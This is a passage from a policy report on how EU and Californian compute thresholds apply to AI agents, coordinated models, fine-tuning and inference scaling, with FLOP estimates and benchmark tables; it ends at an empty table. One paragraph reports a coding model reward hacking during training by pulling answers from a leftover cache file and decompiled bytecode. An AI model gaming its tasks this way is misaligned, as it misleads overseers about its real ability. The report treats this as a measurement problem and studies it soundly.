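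*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the software trade association BSA, claims that the draft guidelines turn a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. This overstates what the draft requires. A provider has to describe the limits on use clearly and coherently in all its materials, which is much easier than preventing every other use. But BSA is right that the phrase "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" can be read more broadly, since almost every use of a general agent is both.

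A customer can also change an agent's status. If a bank uses a general office agent to decide who gets a loan, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The Omnibus added to the original provider's duties in such cases. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the bank technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its agent for high-risk uses.

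### Who supervises an agent

If the same company provides both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both. The Commission's 2025 guidelines base this on Article 75 of the AI Act. If a model's developer also sells a coding agent built on it, the AI Office can therefore examine the weights, the tools and how they work together.

When one company develops a model and another builds an agent on it, the AI Office supervises the model, while national market surveillance authorities are generally responsible for the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this division could delay intervention. An agent can fail because a model with a known weakness has access to a tool that the model's developer never tested it with, and neither authority would automatically know about both the weakness and the tool.

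### When several components count as one system

The draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat some combinations as a single system. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of several agents that feed data to a decision-making system. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. The draft, as quoted by the compliance company Enzai, also covers agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

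Suppose a recruitment product has one agent that copies dates from CVs, another that scores the applicants and a third that writes rejection letters. The agent that copies dates might be exempt on its own, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, but as part of the product it loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the hiring decision.

BSA argues that this could make a company responsible for what others do with its harmless component. A developer might sell a date-copying tool to hundreds of customers, one of which builds it into a hiring system without telling the developer. BSA wants only that customer to be responsible, as Article 25 already provides. The objection is persuasive for components from unrelated companies, but much weaker when one company designs all the parts, which seems to be the Commission's main concern. BSA was still asking for changes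 to the draft in September 2026.

So EU officials are willing to consider several AI components together when they assess a use, but they haven't extended that approach to compute.

### Ten models, merged or coordinated

Suppose there are ten general-purpose models, each trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each is at a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Someone could merge them into one set of weights, in which case the guidelines count the compute behind all of them:

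10 × (2 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Or someone could leave the weights separate and write a program that gives each model part of a task and combines the results. The guidelines have no rule for adding these models together.

| | Merged into one set of weights | Coordinated by software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for comparison with the threshold | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP for each model, with no total |
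| Presumption of systemic risk | Yes | No |
| Duties if one company developed all ten | Systemic-risk duties for the merged model | Ordinary duties for each model |
| Duties if an unrelated company combines them | Usually none as a model provider | None as a model provider, but possibly some as a system provider |

The different results have little to do with the two products' capabilities. A model made by averaging ten others may well be no better than the best of them, while ten coordinated models can divide up a problem and check each other's answers.

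The difference between the two can also be small. If a developer joins all ten as experts in one model, the guidelines give the same total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the developer runs the component that assigns each piece of text to an expert as a separate program, which sends requests to ten servers, there is arguably no single model and no total. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to choose the second design.

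The Commission might designate one of the ten models. According to its page on agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. If one model directs the other nine, the Commission could treat those nine as the lead model's tools and judge the lead model by what it achieves with them. That seems a fair reading of the Act's criteria, though the Commission hasn't tried it. The duties would fall on the lead model's provider, who may have had no part in assembling the system.

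### Other software and internal use in California

SB 53 distinguishes models from systems less clearly. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the EU's definition of an AI system. Someone could therefore argue that a set of coordinated models is itself a model. If one developer trained ten models with 2 × 10^25 operations each, the set would total 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the Californian threshold.

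The argument probably fails, because nobody has trained the set of ten as a whole. Under California's law, a frontier model must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later changes to a preceding model. Still, California's wording leaves more room for the argument than the EU's does. New York's amended law follows California's closely, so the same reasoning should apply there.

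California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion is narrow and does not exempt agents in general. If a model produces the plan and the code for breaking into a power company's network, it has contributed materially, even if a scaffold runs the code. The exclusion would apply if a hospital used a frontier model to write appointment letters and a separate program miscalculated doses.

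It also changes little, because the main definition already covers only risks that the developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model would materially contribute to. Legislators clearly had agents in mind when they wrote that definition, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The difficult cases involve several models sharing the work. One company's frontier model might plan an attack in general terms while another company's small model writes the malicious code. SB 53 doesn't define a material contribution, so the first company could argue that its model's part was too minor to count as material.

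The law also covers a developer's own agents, because a large frontier developer has to assess and report catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. Its framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These duties apply whatever scaffold the company uses, but not to agents that run only on its smaller models, or to another business that runs a frontier model as an agent on its own premises.

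The EU's Code specifies that a developer's tests must include tools or scaffolds, while SB 53 leaves this to the developer's own framework.

### An agent built on a frontier model's API

A company with twenty employees pays for API access to a frontier model that a large developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It builds an agent that logs into customers' networks to find and repair faults. While trying to fix a problem, the agent later breaks into a supplier's network and destroys records worth €3 million.

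| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Did building the agent cross a compute threshold? | No | No |
| What duties did the model's developer have before the break-in? | To assess and reduce systemic risks, and under the Code to test the model with the scaffolds it expects customers to use | To follow its own framework for catastrophic risk |
| What duties did the agent's builder have? | Those for system providers, which are light unless the agent is high-risk | None under SB 53 |
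| Does anyone have to report the break-in under these laws? | Probably the model's developer | No, because the harm is far too small |

In the EU, the agent is probably not high-risk, since Annex III does not list repairing ordinary office networks. That would change if a customer used it as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, or if the company advertised it as suitable for any purpose. The model developer's duty to report an incident depends on finding out about it. The developer may have records of the agent's requests to its API, but the agent's builder has no clear duty under the AI Act to tell it what happened.

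The developer also has practical control because it can cut off the builder's access. It couldn't do that with an open-weight model, though in the EU it would still have systemic-risk duties for the model.

If the company instead builds the same agent from the ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, none of the models' developers has to assess systemic risk, test the models in scaffolds or report serious incidents. The agent's builder still has only the light duties of an ordinary system provider. Nobody has any duties under California's SB 53, and the same would be true in New York. An agent comes closest to falling outside every definition when it combines models below the thresholds for a purpose that no high-risk list includes.

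### Whether the law has a gap

Ansari considers it a serious omission that compute thresholds do not cover inference. He argues that an agent's abilities depend as much on its scaffold as on its model, so a law based only on training misses much of what makes the agent capable. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to move toward the "orchestration layer", the software that directs agents and connects them to other systems. Interactions between agents create risks there that assessing each model separately would not reveal.

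The opposing view is that rules on uses, together with general law, should govern these risks. The law firm Steptoe says agents are already subject to several overlapping EU laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a company that supplies a language-model tool to the police. The company must comply with the high-risk rules, data protection law and any national rules on police data, however many models the tool contains. The company that builds a product also knows more about the product's users and surroundings than the model's developer does.

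A good practical reason not to add up the compute of every model an agent can use is that the total would be an even worse guide to capability than the total for merged weights. Many agents can choose among models from several suppliers. If an agent could use five frontier models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, its total would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it used only one of them for any given task. Adding a sixth model would raise the total without necessarily making the agent more capable.

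But general law deals best with identifiable victims and familiar harms. A court can order compensation for a rejected job applicant or the supplier that lost its records. A twenty-person company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and a court would consider the matter only afterward. Legislators created compute thresholds because they wanted somebody to look for such risks in advance. A frontier model's developer has at least part of that job for agents that contain the model, but nobody has it for agents that contain only smaller models.

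Neither approach deals well with agents that belong to different organizations. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren discusses agents that interact across company boundaries, where nobody can see the whole interaction. These agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude against consumers. One company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent could fall into a harmful pattern even if each company had tested its own agent properly. The draft rule that treats linked agents as one system wouldn't obviously help, since the two agents share neither a purpose nor a provider.

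Directly regulating the running of agents would also depend heavily on the companies that run them. Ansari examines twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use. They are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't highly skilled. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes an open model can also remove its built-in safeguards, leaving only the controls that an outside platform imposes.

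## How much capability can fine-tuning, merging and distillation add for little compute?

Most compute-threshold laws rest on the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model little. The EU's one-third rule, SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and the 10^26 operations that a company must itself use under the California and New York laws are safe limits only if modifications below them rarely give a model important new abilities. Researchers had evidence against that by 2023, and in 2026 several developers who extended large models published enough figures to quantify how much capability a little compute can add.

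### Early estimates of cheap gains

Modifications are hard to compare because a few extra points on a mathematics benchmark aren't the same amount of progress as a few on a general knowledge benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts each improvement into training compute. Its "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's original training compute to reach the same benchmark score without the modification.

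One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Fine-tuning therefore improved the model's results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it took about 0.1 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

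| What developers fine-tuned the model on | Share of the original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | 0.3% | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Explanations written by a larger model | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
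| Carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics |

All four modifications used less than the 15 percent cut-off that Pistillo and Villalobos later proposed, but the gains were very uneven. InstructGPT was not as good overall as a model with 3,900 times the compute, and on many tests it was no better than before fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the estimates were informative as a group.

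Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that many techniques greatly improve performance without adding to the total training compute. She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Pistillo and Villalobos were less worried about ordinary fine-tuning, citing research evidence that it rarely changes a model's underlying abilities.

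### The growing share of reinforcement learning

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2 percent, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-R1, which followed within weeks, reportedly used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training.

OpenAI had already made the same shift. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training compute, whereas o1, o3 and GPT-5 came from applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. By January 2026 the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) were attributing the major gains of recent months to reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety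 Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes post-training as only "moderately compute-intensive".

An approximation in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) makes it possible to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training:

C ≈ 8 × P × T

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the model's attempts. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six.

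The Commission's guidelines leave open whether generating the attempts counts when an ordinary general-purpose model learns this way. The formula helps show how much this matters. Leaving out generation would cut AlphaGo Zero's total by a factor of about 500, but it lowers the total by only a quarter for a language model that trains once on every attempt. The difference is larger if the developer discards many attempts, since those take compute to generate and none to train on.

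Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning's share of training compute should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a tiny model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent of the total as the budget grew. That 32 percent equals 47 percent of the pre-training compute, so a separate company doing the reinforcement learning would pass the EU's one-third threshold. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which pre-training keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls.

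Both results suggest that reinforcement learning helps more when the starting model is better, which matters for any threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute. Neither result is much help in predicting where commercial developers will end up.

### Two Xiaomi models before and after reinforcement learning

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, gives unusually complete figures in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It trained two models and tracked their scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, throughout reinforcement learning. Both are models with several experts, so the compute formula uses only the parameters active for each token. For the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, pre-training took about:

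6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Xiaomi gives the cost of the reinforcement learning in dollars, so the compute can only be estimated. For such estimates, Epoch AI, a research organization, assumes that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of the GPU's peak speed. The estimates below also assume a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 chip.

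| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost of reinforcement learning | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Estimated compute of reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Share of pre-training compute | 2–17% | 1–10% |
| DeepSWE score before | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after | 72.6 | 65.7 |

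Even at the top of the range, the addition is about half of what the one-third rule allows. After reinforcement learning, the small model also scored higher than the large one had before it, although the large one had used about 75 percent more compute in pre-training. Anyone who ranked the two by training compute at that point would have put them in the wrong order, at least for software engineering. (These totals leave out an intermediate training stage.)

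Both models improved on office workflows, visual tasks and Xiaomi's own cybersecurity test, as well as on programming. One training run that uses little compute can therefore raise several abilities together, including cybersecurity skills, which regulators worry about. The results don't show that training in one field improves another, because Xiaomi trained the models on all these kinds of tasks.

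Under EU law, an independent company that had done the same work on published weights would probably have had no duties as a provider.

### A legal model built on Qwen

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, took Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). Its team calculated that this training used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using the hardware method in the Commission's guidelines. Slightly over half of that compute went into further pre-training and most of the rest into reinforcement learning.

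The work began with a brief step that changed the model's values and produced an intermediate version called Snowdon. The main training then produced Thomson.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added in this step | – | 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Average of all benchmarks | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
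| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

On average, Thomson outperformed Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The final training run cost under $450,000, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure they can reuse. A company without that research and infrastructure couldn't get the same result for $450,000.

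They also report improvements in abilities they hadn't targeted. The average for general tasks did rise, from 73.5 to 76.7, but mostly because of the long-document test. Without it, the average rises from 76.0 to 76.9. Snowdon, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, already had nearly all of the long-document gain. So little training probably removed something that had kept the model from using its ability to read long documents, rather than teaching it that ability.

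Coding got slightly worse. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally and often with very little compute.

The compute added to train Thomson, as a share of the original compute, depends on how many tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba used 36 trillion, as the developer of the Commission's 600-million-parameter example did, the original compute was about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Thomson's training would then have added 12.5 percent and Snowdon's about 0.01 percent. Thomson would exceed the one-third threshold only if Alibaba used fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. But if Thomson Reuters could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the Commission's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and Thomson's training used 14 times that.

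Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson isn't a systemic-risk model because 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is far below 10^25. But the Commission's total includes the training of reused weights, and this figure doesn't. The conclusion is probably still right, because with 36 trillion training tokens for the base model, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Cursor's larger modification

Cursor's Composer models are an example of the opposite case, in which the modification uses far more compute than the original model. According to an account relayed by eWeek, Cursor's own training took about three times the compute of the base model, Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lets readers see how much capability this training added.

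| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 scores far higher than its base model on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, it beats the base model by 8.6 points when both run in Cursor's scaffold, but by only 0.7 points when compared with the score that Moonshot, the base model's developer, reported. Cursor trained Composer in the scaffold its customers use, so the model may have partly learned how to work in that scaffold. The Terminal-Bench gain is more convincing because it is at least 10.9 points on either comparison.

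Cursor explains weak results on public tests by arguing that the answers often end up in training data, which inflates scores, and that a fixed, narrow test can make good and mediocre models look alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a related test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 percent and the much stronger GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make a company's private benchmark neutral.

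Some of the gain carries over to tests that Cursor didn't design. The next version, Composer 2.5, built from the same base, scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on one of its harder coding tests.

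However, some of the apparent improvement during training was cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. A rising score in reinforcement learning can therefore partly reflect skill at exploiting flaws in the test.

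Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 may also exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Digital Applied (2026) puts the base model's pre-training at 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and any further training by Moonshot would raise it. If the base model accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute and 15 percent of Composer 2.5's, their totals are about 1.2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both would then be presumed systemic-risk models if they count as general-purpose, even though their largest measured gains are in programming.

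### What students learn from teachers

Distillation can take less compute than the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher model's skill. DeepSeek distilled reasoning from its R1 series into V3 during post-training, which took only 5,000 GPU hours, far too few to include training R1. Xiaomi also used MiMo-V2.6 to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which it published so that others could train it further.

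When a company distills a large model into an existing small one, the small model is the original for the purposes of the one-third rule. Suppose a company takes a 9-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens written by a teacher with 42 billion active parameters. The fine-tuning takes 0.1 percent of the original compute. Generating the teacher's text takes more compute than training on it, but together they take only about 0.25 percent. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold gain for 2.5 percent of the original compute suggests that modifications of this size can matter.

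Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation partly because a student model typically can't surpass its teacher. In kickstarting, however, which Pistillo and Villalobos count as a related form of model reuse, a student starts by following a teacher's demonstrations but can go on to outperform the teacher.

Small models also seem to have more trouble storing facts than learning to reason. The smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) beat the best earlier open model in mathematics and code, but was well behind the larger one on factual knowledge. DeepSeek attributed this to its smaller number of parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) links a similar gap to pre-training. That model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests after DeepSeek increased its compute budget, but had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its total training compute was lower.

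These aren't distillation experiments, but they suggest that a student model trained with little compute may solve equations as well as a much larger model and still lack the facts that a chemist or a lawyer needs. This is more reassuring for dangers that depend on a lot of specialist knowledge than for those that depend on programming, where the smaller DeepSeek model did well. A student connected to a search engine could also look up some of the missing facts.

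### Merged models and their parents

Merging takes so little compute that the fraction would be practically zero whether the merged model was better or worse than both parents, so the fraction doesn't indicate whether merging added capability.

Thomson gained legal skill and lost some coding skill. If another company fine-tuned the same base model to program, someone could average the two models' weights in the hope of keeping both skills, without paying to train either model. Nobody can tell from the compute used whether the merged model will keep both skills or weaken them. Erben and colleagues noted that leading developers routinely merge separately trained branches of their own models, which suggests that merging often helps when the branches have a common origin.

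A developer can choose which branches to train with merging in mind, while an outsider has to use models that others have published. Finding out what an outsider's merge has added requires testing the merged model against the best parent model on each task, because almost any merged model would look useful compared with the parents' average.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves a problem once in sixteen tries already has the ability in some sense. Training that raises this to fifteen in sixteen greatly increases the benchmark score, but may not change the set of problems the model can solve. If training that uses little compute only makes existing abilities more reliable, a careful evaluation of the original model could have found those abilities before the training, and there is less reason to regulate whoever modifies the model.

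*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* offers some support for this view. In its larger models, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell slightly. But Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best result from several attempts both kept rising, which Cursor takes as evidence that the model was learning to reach new solutions.

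The experiments differ so much that both can be right. Cursor used a trillion-parameter model, gave it far more training, and began by teaching it more about code. Epoch AI holds that scaling up reinforcement learning can let a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any number of attempts, but cautions that public data are limited.

Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can turn a model that is useless for long tasks into one that completes them more often than not. An agent that has to complete fifty steps in a row will almost never finish if each step succeeds half the time, but it will finish about 60 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. When answers are easy to check, someone might instead run the original model sixteen times and pick out a correct answer.

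### Measured fractions against the legal thresholds

The following comparison uses the estimates above, including the assumption that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-397B on 36 trillion tokens.

| Modification | Share of original compute | Above 15%? | Above one third? | Total with the base, as a share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdon | 0.01% | No | No | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 post-training | 0.2% | No | No | 3% |
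| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, reinforcement learning | 1–10% | No | No | 4–5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning | 2–17% | Possibly | No | 8–9% |
| Thomson | 12.5% | No | No | 4% |
| Composer 2 | 300% | Yes | Yes | 12% |
| Composer 2.5 | 570% | Yes | Yes | 20% |

The one-third rule clearly separates Cursor from everyone else, which helps decide who should document a model, but it doesn't identify which modifications changed a model's abilities. Lowering the fraction to 15 percent would help very little. A rule that reliably covered Thomson and the MiMo runs would have to start at one or two percent. That is close to what Heim and Koessler considered typical for fine-tuning in 2024, so the rule would also cover a great deal of routine work.

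A more basic problem with a relative threshold is that it allows the most additional training on the models where low-compute training is likely to be most productive. Reinforcement learning seems to achieve more on better base models, and a base model trained with more compute also gets a larger allowance. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could repeat Thomson's entire training 36 times on that model without reaching it.

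Every modification in the table falls far below an absolute threshold on a company's own compute, such as those in California and New York. Cursor may soon pass that threshold by training a new model instead of modifying an existing one. The company says it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. That would be about 2 × 10^26 operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5.

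The EU's cumulative total has the opposite weakness. It includes the base model's compute, so it gives some idea of how capable the model was to begin with, but it barely changes when the model is modified. Snowdon's step greatly changed the model's political answers but left the total the same to three significant figures.

The AI Office's discarded draft, which set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifying ordinary models, would have caught more of these cases. Thomson used about 150 times that amount, and both MiMo runs would also have exceeded the limit if an outside company had done them. Snowdon would still have fallen below it. But the draft would also have imposed duties on many small firms with harmless fine-tunes, since training a model like Qwen3.5-397B on only about 29 billion tokens reaches the limit.

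So no single compute figure is enough. The cumulative total helps identify base models strong enough for a low-compute modification to matter, but deciding whether a particular modification did matter requires testing the model before and after it. Such testing is closer to the Commission's underlying criterion of a "significant change" than to its one-third rule.

To avoid depending on every modifier to run that test, Davidson and colleagues suggested that the original developer keep a "safety buffer". It would introduce protections while its model was still somewhat below the level of capability it considered hazardous, to leave room for later improvements. The MiMo and Thomson results suggest that the buffer would have to be large. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million to gain 14 points on a difficult benchmark, and a competitor with the weights could spend that much within weeks of a release.

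## How much capability can tools, agents and extra inference add without training?

A company can build an agent from models below every compute threshold without anyone having to assess the agent's catastrophic risks. Whether this gap matters depends on what such an agent can do. Extra inference compute can greatly improve results, especially on problems that split into parts or have answers that are easy to check. But the most impressive result from extra inference compute in 2026 came from a frontier model, and published tests have not shown a group of weak models matching a frontier model.

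### How inference compute stands in for training compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason longer before it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so ten times as many reasoning tokens take roughly ten times as much compute.

A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

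1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, but more attempts don't help if it never succeeds. The user also has to find the successful attempt, which is easy when software can test a program or check a formal proof, but much harder for a legal strategy.

A scaffold can also divide a task among many agents, which work in parallel and exchange results. The agents may all be copies of one model.

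Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute generally has about the same effect as using 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters took 10^24 FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes 10^14 FLOP. Its developer wants it to perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the less favorable rate, each answer now takes 1,000 times as much compute, or 10^17 FLOP. Training the larger model would have taken about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP more, so extra inference is the cheaper choice for roughly the first billion answers:

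(9.9 × 10^25) / 10^17 ≈ 10^9

A popular chatbot quickly reaches a billion answers, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. Someone who needs only a few hundred excellent answers can save almost all of the compute by running a smaller model with extra inference. This is awkward for regulators because a person planning a single cyberattack needs few answers.

### One model in different scaffolds

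Few published tests keep a model's weights fixed and change only the scaffold. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 provides an accidental comparison. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the model scored about 8 points lower in Cursor's scaffold than in its developer's test. If the scaffold explains the difference, it changed the score by almost as much as all of Cursor's training did.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *Diversity over Scale*, tested a scaffold on 22 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The scaffold shows a model the best program so far, along with recent crashes and their error messages, and prompts it for a better version. It then scores the new program and keeps it if it is an improvement. In each competition, all the models started from the same program and had 200 rounds to improve it.

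With the same scaffold, Google's Gemma 3 12B removed 3.5 percent of the starting program's error, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B removed 27.6 percent, and Qwen 3.5 122B removed 41.4 percent. The scaffold therefore helped the 122B model about twelve times as much as it helped Gemma. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Meta's Llama 3.3 70B removed only 12.4 percent, less than the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B.

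Better instructions can also improve performance without changing a model's weights. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), automatically improving an agent's instructions raised its success rate by 9.7 percentage points. But extra inference does not always help. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that having a model revise its own answers used more compute than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but was less accurate on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

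### Teams of agents on equal budgets

A team of agents usually uses more compute than a single agent, so a better score may just reflect the extra compute. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving both the same maximum number of steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

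The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, teams led by a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, 81 percent higher than the 0.349 for a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without communicating scored 0.170, compared with 0.568 for a single agent. Each step in that task depends on the previous one, so there was little work to divide. Across all the tasks and team structures, using a team instead of a single agent changed the score by an average of −0.3 percent.

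In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that a message between agents can't contain more information than the reasoning it summarizes, and usually contains less. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't use all the information it has effectively, or when the team has more compute.

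*PACE* (2026) breaks down Tran and Kiela's results by thinking-token budget. With 100 tokens, agents that debated each other beat a single agent by 7.7 percentage points, but this budget was so small that it cut off the reasoning in both setups. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* seems to contradict Tran and Kiela's result. At comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.3 points higher than a single model, and a layered arrangement of several models scored 2.7 points higher. But the single model answered each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, whereas Tran and Kiela's single agent spent its budget on one longer line of reasoning, so part of the disagreement may be about how best to use one model.

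On most of these tasks, team structure adds at most a few points when budgets are equal. Even with more compute, a team doesn't always beat a single agent. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent tied with it at 0.739.

For regulation, though, an equal budget may be the wrong test. A determined user will use as much compute as they can get, and a team of agents may be able to make good use of more compute than one agent can. *WybeCoder* (2026) measured this with GPT-5 on writing programs and proving them correct. For an agent working step by step, starting a second, independent attempt became the better choice after about 22 model calls. For agents that divided the proof into smaller goals, this happened after about 1,200 calls. A safety test that stopped after a few dozen calls could therefore seriously underestimate what the same model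 can do in a well-designed scaffold.

### Several weak models against a stronger one

Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran five small models together, each from a different developer and with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In every round, each model wrote a program, and the software kept the best one if it improved on the current version. The costs in the table are for API use and are a rough measure of inference compute.

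| | Error removed | Programs written per competition | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
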